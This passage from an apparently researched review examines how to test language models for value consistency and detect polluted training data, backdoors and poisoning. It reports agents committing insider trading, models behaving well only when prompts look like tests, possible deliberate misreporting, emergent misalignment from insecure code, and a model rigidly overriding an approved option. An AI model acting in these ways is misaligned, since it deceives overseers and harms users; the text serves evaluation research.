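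These changes had very large effects in four models. Llama 3.3 70B broke the law in 0% of runs with some company names and in 88.7% of runs in another version. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was 71.3 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.2, 70.7 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 48.7 for Qwen3 235B. With 300 runs per version, chance normally moves a rate by only a few points.

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B committed no violations in 27,000 trials. Their values may rule out insider trading however the scenario is worded, or training may have taught them to recognise and refuse this scenario, which had been public since 2023 or 2024. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because all the altered versions kept the structure of the original.

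Libert and colleagues therefore wrote three new scenarios, including one in which an agent notices a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. They tested nine models, most of them from 2026, with five wordings at each of five levels of severity. To allow for chance, they subtracted the variation expected from sampling:

real variance = observed variance − p(1 − p)/n

where p is the average rate of taking the action and n the number of runs per wording. If five wordings give rates of 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% with 100 runs each, the observed standard deviation is 22.4 points, and 21.8 points remain after the correction.

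Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate differed by 99 points between wordings at one level of severity, and GPT-5.4's differed by 97 points at another. These are the largest differences among 15 comparisons for each model, so they aren't typical. Llama 3.3, for example, was almost perfectly consistent on the chemical leak.

The large gaps for newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI do not necessarily show that their predecessors had merely recognised the insider-trading scenario. The new scenarios gave the agent two defensible options, whereas insider trading is plainly illegal. A model with firm values could refuse the illegal trade every time and still choose inconsistently about the leak. A better test would be an unpublished scenario in which one option is as clearly wrong as insider trading.

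### Verdicts, reasons and actions

| What researchers measured | Models | Effect of irrelevant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on everyday conflicts | 4, from 2024–2025 | 7.5% reversed after trivial edits, 24.3% after a change in point of view |
| Probabilities of moral answers | 4, mostly small, from 2024–2025 | Average shifts of up to 48 points |
| Reasons listed | 8, from 2026 | Similar content, different number of reasons |
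| Choices between two treatments | 3, from late 2025 and early 2026 | Under 9% reversed, with a floor of 3% |
| Insider trading by an agent | 7, from 2024–2025 | Gaps of 49–89 points in four models, none in three |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A verdict reduces many considerations to one choice, so when the considerations nearly balance, a small shift can reverse the verdict while the list of reasons stays the same. In the formula for clinical choices, lowering the log-odds by 0.2 moves a nearly balanced case from 52% to 48%, which changes the favoured answer, but moves a clear case only from 95% to 94%. Reversal rates therefore depend heavily on which cases researchers choose. The clinical dilemmas divided physicians but were apparently not close calls for the models, which may be why rewording had so little effect.

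The age of the models could also explain part of the difference. Shaw and colleagues tested mostly small, older models, while Kilov and colleagues tested large, recent ones, but the two teams also measured different things. Running both measures on the same models would separate the two explanations. Age can't explain all of the difference, since some of the largest gaps in the new agent scenarios came from models released in 2026.

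The format of the answer can also make a steady judgement look unstable. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Let p₁ be the chance that a model supports the action when "yes" means support, and p₂ the chance when "no" does. Then

stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and pull of the wording = p₁ − p₂

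A model that answers "yes" 30% of the time when asked about approving something, and "no" 90% of the time when asked about opposing it, has a stance of 0.2, slightly in favour, and a pull of −0.6, where the minus sign means towards "no". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the pull was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, and came mostly from the word "no" itself and partly from the order of the options. Yet when models rated actions on numerical scales, their stances typically varied by only about 0.14 between equivalent forms of the question. Many reversals in yes/no tests may therefore come from how a model answers rather than from a change in its values.

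A low reversal rate can be misleading too. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue moral cases, rewarding the arguments it judged best. After training, swapping the order of two options reversed 6.6% of its verdicts on ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But when each side of the same conflict told the story in turn, the model sided with the narrator both times in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell slightly, from 56.5% to 53.4%.

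### What carries over to polluted data

The researchers in these studies changed the questions but not the models' training data, so a high reversal rate isn't evidence that a model learned from polluted text. Average rates also understate what an attacker might achieve by searching for the most effective wording. The largest gaps that Libert and colleagues found are a better guide, although they came from only a few scenarios.

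Sensitivity to wording also makes it harder to detect the effects of polluted training data. Suppose a developer suspects that a new batch of training examples has made an assistant care less about side effects, and the share of answers with a warning falls from 80% to 60% on one question. If rewording alone can move that share by 20 points, the drop is weak evidence that the training had this effect. A better test is to put the same 50 wordings to the model before and after training. If the change varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average change has a standard error of about 3 points (20/√50), so an average drop of 10 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

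Ordinary model updates change judgements too. When Chandak and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases.

The experiments with distractors are relevant to retrieval and memory, which routinely put unrelated text beside a question. The results suggest that a retrieved page can shift a small model's moral judgement even if it contains no false claims. Recent models listed much the same reasons after an unrelated chat history, but Kilov and colleagues didn't test whether the models' decisions also stayed the same.

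Stable answers aren't evidence that the training data was clean. An assistant that had learned to dismiss side effects in every situation would answer consistently, and a backdoor would stay hidden unless the input contained its trigger.

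## Why tests of value consistency can miss pollution

Polluted models can pass tests of value consistency and clean ones can fail them, mostly because of how people build and score the tests. A more basic problem is that some changes in a model's judgement are improvements.

### One refusal, two possible causes

Suppose an assistant approves a drug for a patient if

p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

where p is the probability that the drug is safe for this patient, and benefit and harm are the weights the assistant gives to a good and a bad outcome. With a benefit of 1, a harm of 3 and p = 0.9, it compares 0.9 with 0.3 and approves.

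Pollution can turn this approval into a refusal by changing a belief or a value. False evidence might lower p to 0.6, or training might raise the weight on harm to 10 while p stays at 0.9. The user gets the same refusal either way. Rewording the question won't show which change caused it, because the assistant may refuse every version in either case.

A better test states the facts in the prompt, so that every assistant works from the same probability:

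| Assistant | Using its own p | When the prompt states p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpolluted | Approves (0.9 > 0.3) | Approves (0.8 > 0.6) |
| False evidence, p = 0.6 | Refuses (0.6 < 1.2) | Approves (0.8 > 0.6) |
| Changed value, harm = 10 | Refuses (0.9 < 1.0) | Refuses (0.8 < 2.0) |

The probability in the prompt must be chosen carefully. An assistant approves when that probability is above harm / (harm + benefit), which is 0.75 for a harm of 3 and about 0.91 for a harm of 10. Both polluted assistants would approve at 0.95 and refuse at 0.5. A tester who doesn't know these thresholds has to try a range of probabilities and see where the decision changes.

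The tester can also ask for the probability in a separate conversation, but this helps only if the stated number reflects what drives the decision. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, collected 16 answers per case from nine models, some probabilities and some decisions. The cases covered kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They estimated the single degree of belief that best explained each model's answers to a case. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive value of the belief inferred from all the other answers. The share was lower for weaker models, which often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the same choice as a bet.

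A model's stated probability can leave out information that its decisions reflect. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, reasoned that if a model's stated probability of a disease contains everything it has picked up about the patient, its diagnosis should not improve a forecast of whether the patient is ill. In four diagnosis tasks, the diagnosis added information for every model. Including it reduced the forecasting error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and about 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, though some of the smaller reductions could be due to chance.

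In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. They then kept the evidence fixed and varied only how bad a wrong decision would be and how the prompt described those consequences. The models changed their probabilities once the prompt mentioned consequences, and also chose actions that didn't follow from the probabilities they had just stated. Fine-tuning on examples of the correct procedure made them much more coherent.

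Those prompts supplied the penalties for each outcome, so the experiment measured whether a model can apply penalties someone else has set. To estimate the penalties a model would set itself, the tester has to leave them out of the prompt. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for clinical decisions. They collected a model's probabilities and diagnoses, then calculated which penalties for a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferred decision would best explain its choices. The calculated penalties matched 61–82% of the decisions, depending on the model. The penalties that models reported when asked matched only 24–60%, so studying a model's choices is a better way to learn what it values than asking it.

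The same experiments showed a problem with stating the facts in the prompt. When the prompt included the correct probability of disease, the models deferred less often, as if they now placed a higher penalty on deferring. The added fact had changed their apparent weights as well as their beliefs. A tester can still compare two versions of a model by giving them identical prompts, since the wording would probably affect both in a similar way, but one version must be free of the pollution.

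### Triggers that random prompts don't contain

If a model gives no bad answers to n random prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The chance of n good answers in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the failure rate, and this falls to 5% when q is roughly 3/n. With 95% confidence, a thousand good answers therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%.

If a trigger appears in one prompt per million, a tester would need about three million random prompts to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. If the model misbehaves only half the time when the trigger appears, the tester would need about six million prompts to have the same chance of seeing the misbehavior.

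Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in deployment by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen 1,000 times a day. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) expect behaviour that nobody saw during development to become prominent after deployment.

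The 3/n bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. The three models that never traded on inside information in 27,000 trials have a combined upper bound of about one violation in 9,000, but only for variants of that one scenario. If an attacker's made-up phrase never appears in ordinary use until the attacker types it, no number of random prompts would be enough to detect its effect.

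Jones and colleagues try to predict rare failures from small samples. Instead of recording whether a query produced a bad answer, they measure the probability P that it would, and convert this to a score:

score = −log(−log P)

Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share scoring above a threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to queries they hadn't tested. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

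Their method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. It probably wouldn't predict a backdoor, because the trigger can sharply raise the probability of a bad answer, and results from prompts without the trigger may not reveal this.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by dividing a rare event into more likely steps. For example, an event that requires six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the previous ones, has a probability of one in a million. Their program searches a model's activations for states that come closer and closer to producing a chosen word. They have tested this only on very small models with up to four layers, and the user must already know which output to look for.

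A more practical test is to use prompts that resemble the suspected training data. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o seemed well aligned on ordinary questions even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. But with only 20% insecure code, it still gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when prompts followed the format of the code examples (31.2% for GPT-4.1). At a rate of 22.3%, a dozen such prompts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one misaligned answer.

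They also repeated the control experiment in which users requested flawed code for educational purposes. Models trained on this data had seemed mostly harmless, but GPT-4.1 became noticeably misaligned when the test prompts also mentioned an educational purpose.

Developers can build such prompts from their own training data, but outsiders have to guess what that data contained. The activation audits and trigger searches described earlier can help identify where to start.

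### No clean copy for comparison

Suppose an assistant calls a herbal product safe in 12% of the cases where it should give a warning. To find out whether pollution raised that figure, a developer needs to know how often the same assistant would have made this mistake without the polluted pages. If the pages were in the pretraining data, there is no version of the assistant trained without them to compare against. Another company's model is a poor substitute because it differs in size, data and post-training. An older version of the assistant may contain the same pollution, and ordinary updates also change its judgements.

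The best answer is to train two matched models, as suggested earlier for the Pravda articles. One keeps the suspected pages in its training data, and the other has similar clean text in their place, so that both get the same amount of training.

The fine-tuning experiments by Clarke and colleagues come close to this design, because they compared models trained on poisoned examples, clean examples and mixtures, and controlled for the amount of training. When Gemma-3-4b-it learned from 600 old bird names and 20,000 current ones, a judge labelled 77.3% of its answers to Michael as 19th-century. With 100 old names and the same total number of examples and training steps, the figure was 7.7%.

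Their results also show that a developer making a matched comparison has to remove only the suspected text from the complete mixture. The poisoned lists of numbers had no effect without the clean ones, so a developer who tested the suspicious batch by itself would have concluded that it was harmless.

Chance differences between training runs make small effects hard to detect. Suppose otherwise identical runs vary in their rate of bad advice with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The difference between the averages of two groups of k runs then has a standard error of

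3 × √(2/k)

With three runs in each group, that is about 2.4 points, so a real change of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. With 24 runs in each group, it is about 0.9 points.

Few developers could afford an extra full-scale run of a frontier model, so matched runs are practical mainly for small models, and the results may not hold for larger ones. In the pretraining experiments described earlier, brand preferences became easier to remove as models grew, while one backdoor became more persistent. A cheaper option is to start two runs from the same saved version late in training, but this measures only the effect of pollution introduced after that point.

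A matched run also removes only the text that somebody already suspects. Any other pollution remains in both models, so the comparison measures the effect of the removed text and doesn't show that the reference model is clean.

### Leaked questions and slanted judges

Published moral dilemmas can end up in training data, often with the answers people consider correct. A model that has learned the answer to a well-known dilemma may repeat it however someone words the question. The model will seem very consistent, but that consistency is weak evidence about how it would judge a new case.

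Testers can try to detect leaked questions, but this is harder in models that have gone through post-training. According to Yang and colleagues, one reason is that assistant-style answers can make a text look as if it was in the training data when it wasn't. Their correction, which uses texts known to be outside the training data, improves detection by at most 7.0% on their overall accuracy measure (AUROC). Writing new cases and keeping them private is safer, but outsiders then can't check whether the cases are fair, so testers may want to publish them after they finish using them.

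Judge models can share the assistant's slant. Let q be the true share of bad answers, s the share of bad answers that a judge catches, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports a rate of

r = qs + (1 − q)f

Suppose an assistant omits a necessary warning from 10% of its answers, and the judge catches 90% of these omissions with no false alarms. The reported omission rate is 9%. The developer then retrains both the assistant and the judge on new data that dismisses side effects. The assistant now omits the warning from 30% of its answers, but the judge catches only 20% of the omissions, so the reported rate falls to 6% even though the actual rate has tripled.

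If people with medical knowledge check a random sample of the answers, they can estimate s and f, and the developer can recover the true rate:

q = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.06 − 0) / (0.20 − 0) gives the correct 30%. When s is close to f, the judge barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and small errors in either estimate make the result useless. The reviewers also need to work without seeing the judge's ratings, and at least some should come from outside the company.

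Some tests don't need a judge model. In the experiments by Libert and colleagues, the agents either called a particular tool or didn't, and a simple program can record which. This kind of test removes the judge's slant but works only for decisions with a few fixed outcomes. Such a test would miss an assistant that recommends the right drug but leaves out the warning.

Having a model rate its own answers is the weakest option. In Chen and colleagues' search experiments, models overrated their answers most when an attack had succeeded.

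### When a prompt looks like a test

Test prompts often look artificial. They may contain a tidy dilemma, two labelled options and a fictional company, which real users rarely provide. If a model has learned to behave well when a prompt has these features, a good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

A model can behave well only on safety tests without hiding anything on purpose. Safety training may link good behaviour to the format of those tests, much as the models trained by Dubiński and colleagues linked misaligned answers to the format of code. If a model's values are consistent, its decisions shouldn't depend on whether a situation looks like a test. A developer can therefore present the same decision once as a formal dilemma and once inside an ordinary work task, then compare the results.

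*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) goes further by using real conversations. The researchers take a representative sample from a deployed service and have the new model write new replies. They look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common each kind will be once the model is in use. After release, they repeat the measurements on real traffic to check their predictions.

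According to the paper, this avoids most of the cues that could reveal a test. It also avoids the need for invented test questions, which may not resemble what people really ask. The method seems well suited to finding a broad slant, such as when an assistant has become too relaxed about side effects, because a large sample should include many health questions.

It is much less suitable for finding backdoors. A sample of past conversations contains a rare trigger only as often as users typed it, so the 3/n bound still applies. The sample also won't include questions about a herbal capsule that went on sale last week. Only companies with access to real conversations can use the method, and outsiders must rely on those companies' reports.

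A model that deliberately behaved better during tests would be even harder to catch. Yamin, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that even their checks on stated probabilities can't rule out that a sufficiently sophisticated model is deliberately misreporting them.

### When a model should change its answer

A model that never changed its verdict would get a perfect score on a rewording test but give bad advice whenever the facts changed. In the drug example, a sound new trial that lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6 should change the verdict from approval to refusal.

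A convincingly forged trial could affect a model that reasons well in the same way a real trial would. Because the model's answers would be identical in both cases, someone would have to check the trial itself to tell whether the model had learned something or been fooled.

Decision theory has fairly clear rules for beliefs. Beliefs should change with the evidence, not merely because more is at stake. But the standard theory takes a person's values as given, so it offers no similar rule for when a model should weigh harm more heavily. A different weight isn't necessarily a sign of pollution, because developers deliberately change models' values in post-training.

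Libert and colleagues try to avoid deciding which values are correct. They argue that verdicts which swing with the wording can't follow any set of values, and propose conditions that should apply whatever those values are. For example, when one relevant feature increases step by step, such as the damage from a chemical leak, the verdict may shift, but it shouldn't move back and forth. Apart from a correction for chance, they measure this as

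net change / total movement

Suppose an agent's rate of taking an action goes from 90% to 70%, 40%, 20% and 5% as the stakes rise. The net change and the total movement are both 85 points, so the score is 1. If the rates are instead 90%, 40%, 70%, 20% and 5%, the net change is still 85 points but the total movement is 145, so the score falls to 0.59.

In one of their scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. It recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2% of the time when it was half the customer's monthly pension. A test that counted every change as an error would rate this as highly inconsistent, though most people would probably consider it good judgement.

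The same model was too rigid in another scenario, where it had to answer a customer's question about data policies at a financial service. It insisted on giving the details itself, even after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Libert and colleagues count this as a failure because everyone involved agreed on the other option and the relevant authority had approved it.

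They concede that others could dispute their judgements about who counts as a legitimate authority. They also warn that training models to score well might produce rigid rule-followers and recommend using the score to check models rather than to reward them.

Even a change of wording can be hard to classify. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models were reluctant to bet. This could be an error or reasonable caution about risk, and they take no position on which. A tester who counts it as an error has made a value judgement before the test begins.

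A model may also have no settled values for pollution to distort. Libert and colleagues say their results could mean either that a model has an underlying policy that the wording partly obscures, or that it has no policy behind its shifting verdicts. Smolin and Wilder's findings support something like the first explanation for the beliefs of the most capable models, at least in simple yes-or-no problems, but they don't show that the same holds for values.

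Who may change a model's values is partly a question of authority. A hospital's doctors are probably entitled to instruct an assistant to give more weight to bleeding in older patients, but if a seller's web pages make the assistant give it less weight, they distort its values. Libert and colleagues cite work by Kasirzadeh (2024) on who has the authority to make such choices and in which contexts. But authority doesn't settle every case. If a hospital instructed its assistant to give more weight to cost, patients could reasonably object even though the hospital runs the system.

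Before a test, testers can at least list the changes that should affect the verdict, the direction of each effect and the people who approved the list. If they publish the list, patients and doctors can challenge individual entries, such as whether a drug's price should affect the advice. The testers can then count both unjustified reversals and failures to make justified ones. Suppose two assistants each face 100 irrelevant changes and 100 changes that should reverse the verdict. One never changes its answer, so it makes no unjustified reversals but misses all 100 justified ones. The other makes 5 unjustified reversals and misses 10 justified ones. A test that counts only unjustified reversals would rank the first assistant higher.
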